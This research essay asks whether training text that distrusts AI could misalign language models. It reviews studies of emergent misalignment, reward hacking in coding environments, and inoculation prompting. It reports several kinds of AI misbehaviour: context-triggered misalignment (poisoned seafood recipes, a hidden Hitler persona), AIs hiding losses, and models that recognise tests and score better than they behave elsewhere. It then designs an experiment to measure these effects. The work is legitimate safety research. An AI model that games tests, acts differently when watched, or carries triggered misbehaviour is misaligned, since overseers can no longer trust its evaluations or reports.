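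Its excuses may come from how the documents portray AIs. In one test question from Tice and colleagues, the misaligned option has an AI hide an observation about itself from its developers, on the grounds that being maximally helpful is "clearly good". A model that learned from characters like this might overfish while sincerely calling it fair. By contrast, the antisocial documents state people's selfish motives openly, and the model trained on them wrote openly selfish plans.

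### Whether distrust of AI would do the same

The strongest reason to expect a similar effect is that the antisocial documents changed the model's own character, even though they were about users. The documents are articles and discussions that make general claims about users and give examples, with no sample replies for the assistant to imitate. If claims about users can make an assistant deceitful, claims that AI assistants are deceitful might do so more easily, since the model is an AI assistant.

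It also took little text to change the model's beliefs. When antisocial documents made up 1 percent of the training tokens and web pages the rest, the model endorsed the claims about exploitative users 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on web pages alone. That 1 percent was about 130 documents, which the model saw about three times each. But the researchers measured only beliefs and trust-game decisions at these lower shares, so their results don't show whether 130 documents would also make a model malicious. A 1 percent share at the end of training could also have more effect than the same share spread through pretraining.

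The AI misconduct documents are the best reason to doubt that distrust of AI would have the same effect. They show AI behaving badly, and the training method was the same, but the model's alignment rating did not fall. Text that only expresses distrust of AI should do no more damage. Still, the misconduct documents differ from the antisocial ones in genre and scenarios as well as in whom they accuse. Kumar and colleagues also did not measure persona directions in the model trained on the misconduct documents, so its persona could have shifted without the change appearing in its answers.

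The difference may arise because the two corpora evoke different characters. Thousands of portraits of scheming managers and lawyers might strengthen the kind of human characters that emerged in misaligned copies of GPT-4o, while stories about AIs that rationalize their choices might not. If so, training text that encourages suspicion of AI would be less dangerous than text that encourages suspicion of people, because it gives the model fewer human villains to predict.

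Distrust of users and distrust of AI also differ in how they bear on a model's behavior. Users take part in every conversation, so a model that thinks they are exploitative has a reason to treat them differently every time. A model that learns to distrust AI systems might mainly become wary of other AIs, unless it also concluded that it should act the way the text describes AI.

Some of the measured malice may also reflect the language of the training documents more than a new character. In one fishery discussion among five antisocial models, two agents began to analyse a request that nobody had made, to summarize some findings. In the style of the documents, they declared that its real purpose was to discredit a colleague. A model that has learned to describe every interaction as exploitation could likewise score badly on a questionnaire about manipulation because it is repeating that language.

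The parallel is therefore closest for text that makes detailed accusations. An essay claiming that most AI assistants secretly work against their users, and giving a selfish motive for each example, would differ from the antisocial documents only in whom it accuses. A newspaper column by someone who doesn't want to give an AI access to her bank account makes no such claim, and neither does a security guide that recommends monitoring. The experiment gives little reason to expect either kind of text to make a model malicious.

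## Distrustful system prompts in training conversations

A developer who follows a security guide's advice may write distrust into the system prompt. Ruth, for example, might begin her bookkeeping AI's instructions with "We suspect that you hide losses." This suspicion text addresses the model directly and can affect it in two ways. While the prompt is present, it changes the activations that produce the reply, and that effect ends with the conversation. If the developer also trains the model on the conversation, the weights change, and the model may behave differently in later conversations without such a prompt.

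A prompt that makes a model lie more while it is present can make the model lie less after training. This is possible because fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the reply, so the model has to change less if the prompt already made that reply likely.

### Four kinds of training example

Suppose the firm lost $4,000 in March and Ruth asks about it. The AI can report the loss or hide it. After a neutral prompt ("You keep the firm's books"), it would hide the loss 1 percent of the time. After Ruth's accusation it would do so 20 percent of the time, perhaps because the AIs that people accuse in stories are often guilty. These numbers are invented, but they give a loss for each kind of training example, as the negative logarithm of the reply's probability:

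| | Honest reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral prompt** | −ln 0.99 = 0.01 | −ln 0.01 = 4.6 |
| **Distrustful prompt** | −ln 0.80 = 0.22 | −ln 0.20 = 1.6 |

To see what the model learns from each, split its tendency to lie into a general part *g*, which is there under every prompt, and a part *c* that this prompt adds. If *p* is the probability of the lie, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = g + c$$

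After the neutral prompt, *c* is 0 and *g* is −4.6. The accusation adds 3.2 to their sum. Training the model to lie 95 percent of the time requires raising the sum by 7.5 after the neutral prompt, but by only 4.3 after the accusation. If a prompt made the lie 95 percent likely before training, the model would already meet that target, so training would not need to change its general character.

For honest replies the effect is reversed. Each training step moves the sum in proportion to the probability the model gave the dishonest reply, which is 0.01 after the neutral prompt and 0.20 after the accusation. An honest reply therefore moves the sum twenty times as far toward honesty after the accusation, because that prompt made a lie more likely.

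All this assumes that the accusation makes lying more likely. If Ruth added that an accountant checks every entry, the AI might lie only 0.2 percent of the time. A lie would then have a loss of 6.2 and require a bigger change than after the neutral prompt, while training on an honest reply would barely change the model. The example also leaves open whether training changes *g*, which affects the model everywhere, or *c*, which affects it only under this prompt and similar ones.

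### Harmful replies after a prompt that calls for them

Inoculation prompting relies on the bottom right cell of the table. Two groups developed the idea independently and published it in the same month. In the simplest experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all-caps Spanish answers to math problems, with the system prompt "You always respond in Spanish." When they replaced that prompt with a neutral one that asked for brevity, the model answered in all-caps English 75 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a model trained without the Spanish prompt. Because the training prompt already called for Spanish, the model mainly learned to use capitals.

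They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example almost eliminated the broad misalignment when they tested the model without that prompt, though the model still wrote insecure code.

The wording of the prompt matters. A prompt saying that the code "often has a subtle error of some sort" also worked, but replacing that remark with one about users often asking for code removed the protection. The model must also already associate the prompt with the behavior being trained. In another experiment, the researchers first taught Qwen to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on German answers. With "You are Alice" as the training prompt, it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same prompt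 gave no protection, and the model switched to German as Bob. By analogy, "You are an untrusted model" should inoculate only a model that already expects untrusted models to behave badly.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested four other kinds of flawed data: code written to pass only the visible test, restaurant ratings with a misleading pattern, flattery of users who propose answers to mathematics problems, and toxic replies from Reddit. In each case, a suitable prompt reduced the bad behaviour and mostly preserved the skill the data was meant to teach. The more a prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it usually worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

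The base model Qwen 2 7B did not fit this pattern, because the prompts protected it even though none of them made it cheat on code before training. This may not contradict the loss explanation, since a prompt can make a reply far more probable without making it common enough to observe. If the chance of cheating rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss falls from 13.8 to 6.9, but a sample of a hundred replies will probably contain no cheating in either case. Measuring the loss on the training replies would therefore be a more sensitive check than counting bad replies.

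#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, so the prompt also affects which replies it learns from. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test of this kind that MacDiarmid and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. Models that had learned to cheat in the company's coding environments became broadly misaligned, and inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic has since begun using the method to train Claude.

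In a replication, Jose and Stastny found that models that learned to cheat under inoculation prompts scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. But they also report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from the prompts.

#### Prompts that forbid the behaviour

A prompt that forbids cheating should have the opposite effect if it makes cheating less likely, because each example of cheating then requires a bigger change to the model. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar result in an experiment that changed activations rather than prompts. Models that they pushed away from a malicious persona while training on bad medical advice ended up more misaligned.

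A preliminary result from Tan and colleagues suggests that mentioning a trait in a training prompt can sometimes be enough to inoculate a model against it. They trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls. Afterwards it named the owl as its favourite animal 25 percent of the time, up from 10 percent. Training prompts about loving owls and about hating owls both prevented this rise, but one about loving birds did not. Number lists are unusual training data, so this may not apply to ordinary replies. If it does, the prompt "never hide losses" might inoculate a model in much the same way as "you hide losses".

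### Honest replies after a prompt that invites harm

Anthropic has tested the combination in the bottom left cell of the table, using a prompt that encourages misconduct. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant resisting temptation, they usually added instructions to the system prompt only while generating the replies, and removed them before training. But they included one instruction, labelled "Ruthless", during training. It contained the line "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals" and a direction to consider the model's own long-term interests. This instruction increases misconduct when it is present, but training with it placed before well-behaved replies reduced the model's misconduct more than training without it.

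This matches the prediction in the table, but Kutasov and colleagues mention the result in only one line of an appendix and do not say how large the extra reduction was.

Azarbal and colleagues developed a related method called recontextualization, which Dubiński and colleagues summarize. The method generates replies using prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model on those replies as if they were responses to prompts that permit it. The model learns to behave well even when its instructions permit misbehaviour.

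Wichers and colleagues offer a formula that covers both good and bad replies:

$$\text{change in trait} = k\,(T^{*} - T_s)$$

Here T* is how strongly the training replies show the trait, T_s is how strongly the prompt brings it out before training, and *k* is the share of the learned change that carries over to ordinary prompts. For Ruth's AI, with lying as the trait, training on replies that lie after the accusation gives a change of *k*(1 − 0.20), or 0.80*k*, and training on honest replies gives −0.20*k*. The second figure can't be exactly right, since a model that lies 1 percent of the time under ordinary prompts can't lie 20 percentage points less, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

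In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, *k* was close to 1 for most of the 32 combinations of prompt, training data and trait. In one case, the prompt brought out more of a trait than the training replies contained, and training then reduced the trait, as the formula predicts. A prompt that asked for playful replies stopped the model from learning playfulness, but as a side effect it also stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful replies tend to be empathetic. An accusation of dishonesty could have similar side effects on any trait that models associate with dishonesty.

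Wichers and colleagues also added their inoculation prompts to clean data, where the replies showed none of the bad behaviour. They found no significant loss of task performance, although one model became worse at following instructions. Pairing a bad prompt with good replies therefore seems fairly safe, at least when the prompt is a request.

### Misbehaviour that returns with the context

The main objection to inoculation prompting is that it may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Owain Evans, whose group discovered emergent misalignment, gave an example in an interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast in mid-2026. His group trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with a smaller number of seafood recipes that contained poison. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested something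 like stealing cargo from ships.

Dubiński and colleagues, including Evans, report that when a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip but gave one 8.7 percent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip. A developer who did not know about the seafood recipes would have little reason to ask the model about fishing.

Inoculated models have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it under other system prompts. It gave misaligned answers even under a prompt as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor copies trained on secure code did. The inoculated model's highest rate of misaligned answers across the prompts was 31 percent.

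Dubiński and colleagues' most extreme example used 90 harmless questions, such as who the assistant's favourite composer was, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained model said its name was Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same formatting as the training data. They then trained ten copies with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." When tested without that prompt, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name at most 1 percent of the time, but those seven gave it almost every time when the prompt was present. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led copies to give his name at a substantial rate, although the results varied a lot between copies.

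In terms of the earlier formula, inoculation kept *g* low by letting *c* grow, and *c* was tied to the prompt's wording as well as its meaning. A model that learned to lie after "We do not trust you" might therefore also lie after "We trust you completely".

The effect is smaller when the training replies come from the model itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and honest help with everything else. On non-trivia questions under the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. After training on its own answers, it showed no misalignment under prompts with a similar or opposite meaning. In two other models, the misalignment tied to the prompt grew with the loss on the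 training replies, which fits the idea that surprising replies force larger changes in the model.

This may partly explain why the method worked well for Anthropic, whose models learned from their own replies and reasoned before answering. But Anthropic's tests left out the inoculation prompt, so they would not have detected misbehaviour that depended on it.

Later training on good examples reduces the problem but may not remove it. After further training on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model previously trained to write insecure code passed the standard tests. But when prompted to answer in a code template, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times as often as without the template. Even that low rate could mean many misaligned answers from a popular assistant.

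### What distrustful prompts do while they are present

A distrustful prompt acts like these inoculation prompts, and the predictions from the table apply, if it makes bad replies more likely while it is present. If it makes the model more careful, the predictions reverse.

In the studies above, the content of the prompt mattered. The "Ruthless" instruction increased misconduct, but telling the original GPT-4.1 that it did not have to follow any rules did not make it give misaligned answers to the standard questions. Neither prompt expresses distrust. Lu and colleagues did see a model drift when a user doubted its sincerity, but the drift took a whole conversation, and the doubts came from the user, not the developer.

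In a related test of threats, WUJI (2026, *Trust Over Fear*) found that Claude Sonnet 4 debugged code no more thoroughly when a system prompt threatened to replace it than with no special prompt, though WUJI also publishes the trust-based prompt that did best in the comparison. Debugging effort is also weak evidence of honesty, since a model could search for bugs just as hard and still lie about what it found.

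### Which predictions carry over to distrust

Most inoculation prompts request or permit bad conduct, whereas a distrustful prompt accuses the model or warns it. A model that cheats after being told that cheating is fine is following instructions. But if Ruth accuses her AI of lying and it then lies, it confirms her accusation. Her prompt makes the lie easier to predict but does not excuse it.

An excuse may not be necessary, though. The prompt about subtle errors in code protected the model even though it only described a fault, much as Ruth's accusation does, and neither requested the errors nor approved of them. But that prompt stated the fault as a fact about the model, while Ruth only suspects one. A model might take "You hide losses" as a description of the role it should play, and "We suspect that you hide losses" as a reason to prove Ruth wrong.

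The prediction about harmful replies therefore also applies to specific accusations that make those replies more likely. Training on lies that follow one of these accusations should damage the model's general character less than training on the same lies after a neutral prompt. A vague statement that the developer monitors the model would probably protect it no better than the remark about users asking for code. If that statement makes the model lie less, the lies that remain in the training data should do more damage.

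Training on honest replies to accusations should make a model more honest, or at worst have little effect. Accusations are probably paired with honest replies more often than with dishonest ones, because developers try to choose good replies for supervised fine-tuning. The risk is greater in reinforcement learning, where a grader can reward a lie by mistake.

Prompts that emphasize surveillance are an exception. Suppose a model would lie 30 percent of the time when it believes nobody is checking and 5 percent of the time when the prompt says somebody is. Training on an honest reply then pushes the model toward honesty with a strength of 0.30 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The warning inoculates the model against learning honesty, because it already produces most of the honest behaviour. A developer who put such a warning in every training conversation could end up with a model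 that is honest mainly when it sees the warning.

The objection from Evans and his colleagues also applies here, and it is probably the most important one for anyone testing these prompts. A model trained on lies told under suspicion may lie only when people suspect it, much like a model that has learned the plot in which an accused AI turns out to be corrupt. Tests that use only ordinary questions would miss this. The trigger could be as common as "I don't believe you", which people say to chatbots for many innocent reasons.

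## Experiments that would answer the question

No published study appears to have trained a model on text that distrusts AI, held the AI's conduct fixed, and then measured persona directions. Kumar and colleagues came closest, but their documents cast suspicion on users. Tice and colleagues measured only behaviour, and the web pages in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* contained little distrust of AI. A team could assemble most of this experiment from existing parts.

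### Nine corpora from one set of outlines

The team needs one corpus for each of the nine combinations of attitude and conduct, and the corpora should differ in nothing else. The team can write them from shared outlines, as in the study of distrusted users. One outline might describe a trade-magazine feature about a small firm that hands its accounts to an AI. In three versions the AI hides a loss, in three it reports the loss, and in three the feature covers only the purchase and the staff training. In each group of three, the staff distrust the AI in one version, have no opinion of it in another, and trust it in the third.

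The versions will differ in what the AI does, as well as in attitude, unless someone checks them, because it is easy to add an act by the AI when writing a distrustful article. A second model should therefore list every act that each document attributes to an AI, and the team should discard any set whose lists differ. Half of the distrustful documents should present the AI as careless and half as ill-intentioned, because only an ill-intentioned AI is a malicious character. Each document should fit into one training sequence, so that the model never sees an accusation without the evidence that clears the AI.

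Models often miss a document's denials, so training on even carefully written articles about wrongly accused AIs may teach a model that the AIs were guilty. After training, the team should ask each model what the AIs in such articles usually did. If the models' answers vary with the documents' attitude toward AI, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of distrust.

The main result is the difference between the suspicious and neutral corpora in the honest column. The same difference in the column where the AI's conduct is not shown gives a second estimate, closer to the effect of a wary columnist's writing.

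### Controls

Several things other than distrust of AI could make a trained model differ from the original, and testing each one requires its own training text.

| Training text | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | Training an assistant on documents of any kind changes it |
| Articles about AI with no attitude toward it | The subject of AI is enough |
| The distrustful articles, rewritten about a human clerk | Distrust of anyone is enough |
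| The distrustful articles, rewritten about a set of scales | The vocabulary of doubt is enough |
| Stories in which an AI's office floods and nobody is to blame | Gloom is enough |
| False but harmless claims about AI | Learning to assert something it disbelieves changes the model |

The neutral corpus, which doesn't describe conduct, already controls for AI as a topic. The experiment also needs both the clerk and the scales. It needs the scales because text expressing distrust of people may itself do harm, and it needs the clerk because distrust of scales can't include suspicion of malice.

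The last control would measure how much of the effect comes from training a model to say things it disbelieves. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The answers contained nothing harmful, but the more strongly the model disbelieved them, the more misaligned it became. In mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent as the training answers became more wrong. If a model starts out believing that AI assistants are mostly honest, training it to state the opposite could misalign it for this reason alone. The control would therefore train the model on a harmless falsehood that it disbelieves just as strongly, such as that a Portuguese bank built the first chatbot in 1931.

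Documents may carry less of this risk than assistant replies do. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained the model on 12 false facts in two ways. For 11 of the 12 facts, answers written to assert the falsehood caused more misalignment than answers written around a coherent world in which it was true. The model believed the falsehoods more deeply after training on the coherent-world answers. The team should therefore measure the model's belief in each corpus's main claims before and after training.

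### Dose, form and stage

With a budget of 100 million training tokens and documents of about 1,000 tokens each, doses of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent distrustful text correspond to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 documents. Web pages fill the rest, so every model gets the same amount of training. The 10 percent dose exceeds the share of distrustful text on the web, since even a very broad blocklist flagged only 9.3 percent of a web corpus as related to AI. An effect that appears only at 10 percent would therefore be weak evidence about ordinary pretraining, but finding no effect at that dose would be reassuring.

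A parallel set of training runs should use conversations. For each request, researchers would take one honest reply and one harmful reply and place each after a distrustful, a neutral and a trusting system prompt, with the system prompts masked from the loss. The original model should write the replies where it can, because training on replies that are improbable under the model changes it more. Tests should then cover the training prompt, its opposite, no system prompt, and a user who says "I don't believe you", since misbehaviour can appear only when the training context is present.

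The cheapest way to begin is to train a finished assistant on the documents. The team should then repeat the important comparisons by adding the documents to the midtraining of an open base model and giving every copy the same ordinary post-training. For that stage, Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, followed by 270,000 preference pairs. Measuring each copy before and after post-training would show whether a shift survives it.

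Base models do not reliably answer questions, so the earlier measurement needs a different format, such as sentence completion. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) introduces 240 unfinished sentences that both base models and assistants can complete. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote that it would get a gun.

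### Measuring the persona

The team should fit its directions before training on the documents. Otherwise it could search thousands of candidates and pick one that happened to move. The directions should include ones for malice and dishonesty, the persona directions that Nadaf found by varying only the description of the speaker, the Assistant Axis, and random directions for comparison. For the midtraining runs, the team can fit them on a copy of the model that went through the same post-training without the extra documents.

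Persona shifts should be measured on the assistant's own replies to questions unrelated to AI, such as how to remove a wine stain, because any model that reads an essay about deceitful AI must represent deceit to follow the essay. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used 50 neutral questions with no system prompt, and expressed each shift in standard deviations from the original model. Training on wrong answers shifted dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism most.

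A model that writes odd replies will have odd activations whatever its persona, so the experiment should also measure each model's activations on a fixed set of replies written by the original model. A real persona shift should appear both on those replies and on the model's own.

Some directions will track a subject rather than a character. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested published deception detectors on honest text with deceptive-looking features, including obvious sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and the translation of somebody else's lie. The detectors often raised false alarms. Researchers can run the same check here by asking the original model to translate a fictional AI's threats into French and dropping any direction whose activation rises sharply.

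Even a good direction responds to changes other than the one it is meant to measure. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice. Correct advice alone shifted the model's power-seeking reading about twice as much as the further shift from harmful content, although the correct advice did not make the model's behaviour worse. Shifts should therefore be measured relative to the neutral corpus.

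Projecting the documents onto the persona directions, without training a model on them, could miss differences in their effects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did this with their two versions of each false fact and got about the same projections, even though one version misaligned the model more.

### Measuring behaviour

In the usual test, a language model judges answers to a few open-ended questions. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and cutoffs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Many studies also use a judge prompt containing the phrase "I am worried it might be harmful", which may bias the verdict. The team should choose the judge, its prompt and the cutoffs in advance, use them for every model, and have people score a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

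Harmless training can also raise the rate. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular tastes in art, 5.9 percent of its coherent answers were misaligned, and scatological text produced 4.5 percent. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) deals with this by fine-tuning each model on six harmless subjects, including geography and music theory. It counts misalignment as having emerged only if the rise exceeds

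$$\tau = \hat\mu + K\hat\sigma$$

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the change across the six harmless runs, and K is a multiple chosen by the researcher. The team could set such a floor from its control corpora.

The tasks should include ordinary advice, questions about AI, and long jobs with tools, none of which resembles a training document. Small changes need a finer measure than counting bad answers. Nadaf wrote down one misaligned answer a⁺ and one aligned answer a⁻ of similar length for each question q, and tracked the gap between their log-probabilities:

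$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p(a_i^{+}\mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^{-}\mid q_i)\right]$$

M can rise while misaligned answers are still too rare to appear in a sample. Interpreting a rise in M also requires a comparison with the neutral corpus, because even code framed as educational raised M in Nadaf's experiments.

Reasoning can also hide a change caused by training. Kaplan's model was trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. When it reasoned before answering questions about its own self-interest, it gave good answers 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. The team should test every model with and without reasoning.

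#### A known dose of harm

The experiment should train one set of models on harmful medical advice and a matched set on correct answers to the same questions. If the harmful advice neither makes the models misaligned nor moves their persona directions, the experiment could not have detected an effect of suspicion text either. Insecure code could fail this test. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on it, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. Bad medical advice is a better choice because it causes misalignment in much smaller models.

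This control is more useful if the team mixes the harmful and correct answers in several proportions. If the tests can detect the effect of a dataset that is 25 percent harmful but not one that is 5 percent harmful, a null result for suspicion text would suggest that its effect is smaller than that of the 25 percent dataset, though it could still be as large as that of the 5 percent dataset.

The team should also save copies of the model throughout training, because a test at a single early point could miss a late effect. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, a model had learned 93 percent of the insecure-code task before any misalignment appeared.

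### Models that recognize a test

Test recognition is a particular problem here because distrustful documents often describe an AI under scrutiny. A model trained on them could recognize a test and score better on it while behaving worse elsewhere. OpenAI did not control for test recognition in its midtraining experiment. According to Kaplan, an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

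Two judge models gave Kaplan's own questions an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. Across 30 questions about self-interest, those that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. But the original model and the copies trained on medical advice mentioned being tested on only 11 to 15 percent of questions, compared with 75 percent when 100 harmful exchanges preceded each question. The model's answers did not get worse after those exchanges. The exchanges may have had no effect on the answers, or the model's recognition of the test may have masked one.

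The team should therefore compare how often each trained model mentions a test, using a word list chosen in advance, and include tasks from real conversations that few models would mistake for tests. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so the team should also intervene on the activations. Hua and colleagues studied a model that added type hints only when it thought someone was evaluating it. By adjusting its activations, they could make it behave during a test as it did with ordinary users. If the same adjustment made the model trained on suspicion text behave worse but didn't change the model trained on neutral text, the first model's good test scores were misleading.

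### Testing for a cause

Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does, what its behaviour causes in the world, and why the behaviour occurs. The claim that text treating AI as untrustworthy affects models through a misaligned persona is about why, so evidence for it requires an intervention. In their view, weaker evidence such as a worrying behavioural result can still justify monitoring or further study, provided that nobody describes it as proof of a mechanism.

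If both the persona and the behaviour change, the team should ablate the misaligned-persona directions and, separately, cap movement along the Assistant Axis, then repeat the tests on which the model got worse. Ablating random directions should have no effect, and the model should stay coherent and competent throughout.

In a second version of the test, the team deletes the directions while the model trains on the distrustful articles, as Nadaf did when training on bad advice. The team then needs to check that the model still learned to predict the articles.

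### How many answers and how many runs

Suppose that a model gives misaligned answers 2 percent of the time after neutral text and 5 percent after suspicious text. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of independent answers from each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0671}{0.0009} \approx 585$$

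A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so 590 is a sensible target. Comparing smaller rates takes far more answers. Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4 percent from 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 per model.

Answers to the same question are not independent, however. If each question gets m answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective number of answers is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

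With ρ at 0.1, asking eight questions 74 times each produces 592 answers, but they carry only as much information as about 71 independent ones. Asking 240 questions three times each produces 720 answers, equivalent to 600 independent ones. Giving both models the same questions recovers some of the lost precision, but new questions are still a much better use of money than repeated ones. Most studies of emergent misalignment instead repeat a few questions many times. The Bonn group, for example, used eight questions with 30 answers each, which is enough to detect a rate of 25 percent but not a rise of 3 percentage points.

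Comparing two trained copies of a model shows only that those two copies differ. To attribute the difference to the text, an experiment has to repeat the training runs with different random seeds, because a second run on the same text may turn out differently. In three of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models, insecure code caused significant misalignment in one run but not in the other. Kaplan found that internal readings from two runs on the same text differed by up to about 20 percent of the full shift on some traits, while changing the test prompts moved them by only 1 to 3 percent.

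If the true rate varies between runs with standard deviation σ, and each of k runs per arm supplies n effective answers, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

and the smallest difference that the experiment will detect 80 percent of the time is about 2.8 times that. Take σ to be 1.5 percentage points, a guess that the team would replace with a figure from pilot runs. With 600 effective answers per run and p at 3.5 percent, a single run per arm could detect only a difference of 6.6 points. Detecting 3 points takes about six runs per arm, after allowing for the uncertainty of estimating σ from so few. Unlimited answers from every run would reduce that only to about five.

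Six runs for each of nine corpora at three doses makes 162 runs before any controls, which is too many to start with. It is better to begin at the 10 percent dose with only the suspicious and neutral corpora from the honest column and the column without conduct. Those four corpora take 24 runs, plus the controls. The lower doses and the other five corpora can wait until these runs show an effect.

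The team should also name its main comparison in advance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one looks significant.

### What each result would show

In this table, "moves" and "worsens" mean relative to the neutral corpus with the same conduct, and "capping" covers ablation too.

| Persona direction moves | Behaviour worsens | Capping removes the effect | Interpretation |
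|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Distrust misaligns the model through the persona |
| Yes | Yes | No | The text has both effects, but the persona does not maintain the behaviour |
| Yes | No | Nothing to remove | The persona is more active without visible harm |
| No | Yes | No | The text works another way, or through a direction nobody measured |
| No | Yes | Yes | The behaviour depends on the direction, but the text did not strengthen it |
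| No | No | Nothing to remove | Any effect is too small to detect |

Capping usually removes only part of an effect, so the team should report what fraction it removes and how much capping random directions removes. If capping fails after training, the team should try deleting the directions during training before rejecting the mechanism.

If the direction moves but behaviour does not, the next step is to continue training on the same text and test how the model behaves when it is accused. Fine-tuning the model on a few ambiguous examples of good conduct could also show whether the text has changed what it learns from them.

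If the direction is unchanged but capping still improves behaviour, the capping itself is suspect. It may only have made hostile answers harder to write, as subtracting the dystopia feature may have done in Gemma 3.

A null result is informative only if the harmful advice produced its usual effect in the same model. It should be reported with a bound, because "no more than 2 points worse" is more useful to a developer than "not significant". Behaviour could also improve, as it did in OpenAI's chat tests after training on misconduct documents, so the statistical test should be two-sided.

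If text that distrusts AI does turn out to be harmful, developers could decide what to filter by comparing the effects of documents about careless AIs with those of documents about ill-intentioned ones. If only the documents about ill-intentioned AIs cause harm, developers could keep articles that only warn readers to check an AI's arithmetic.
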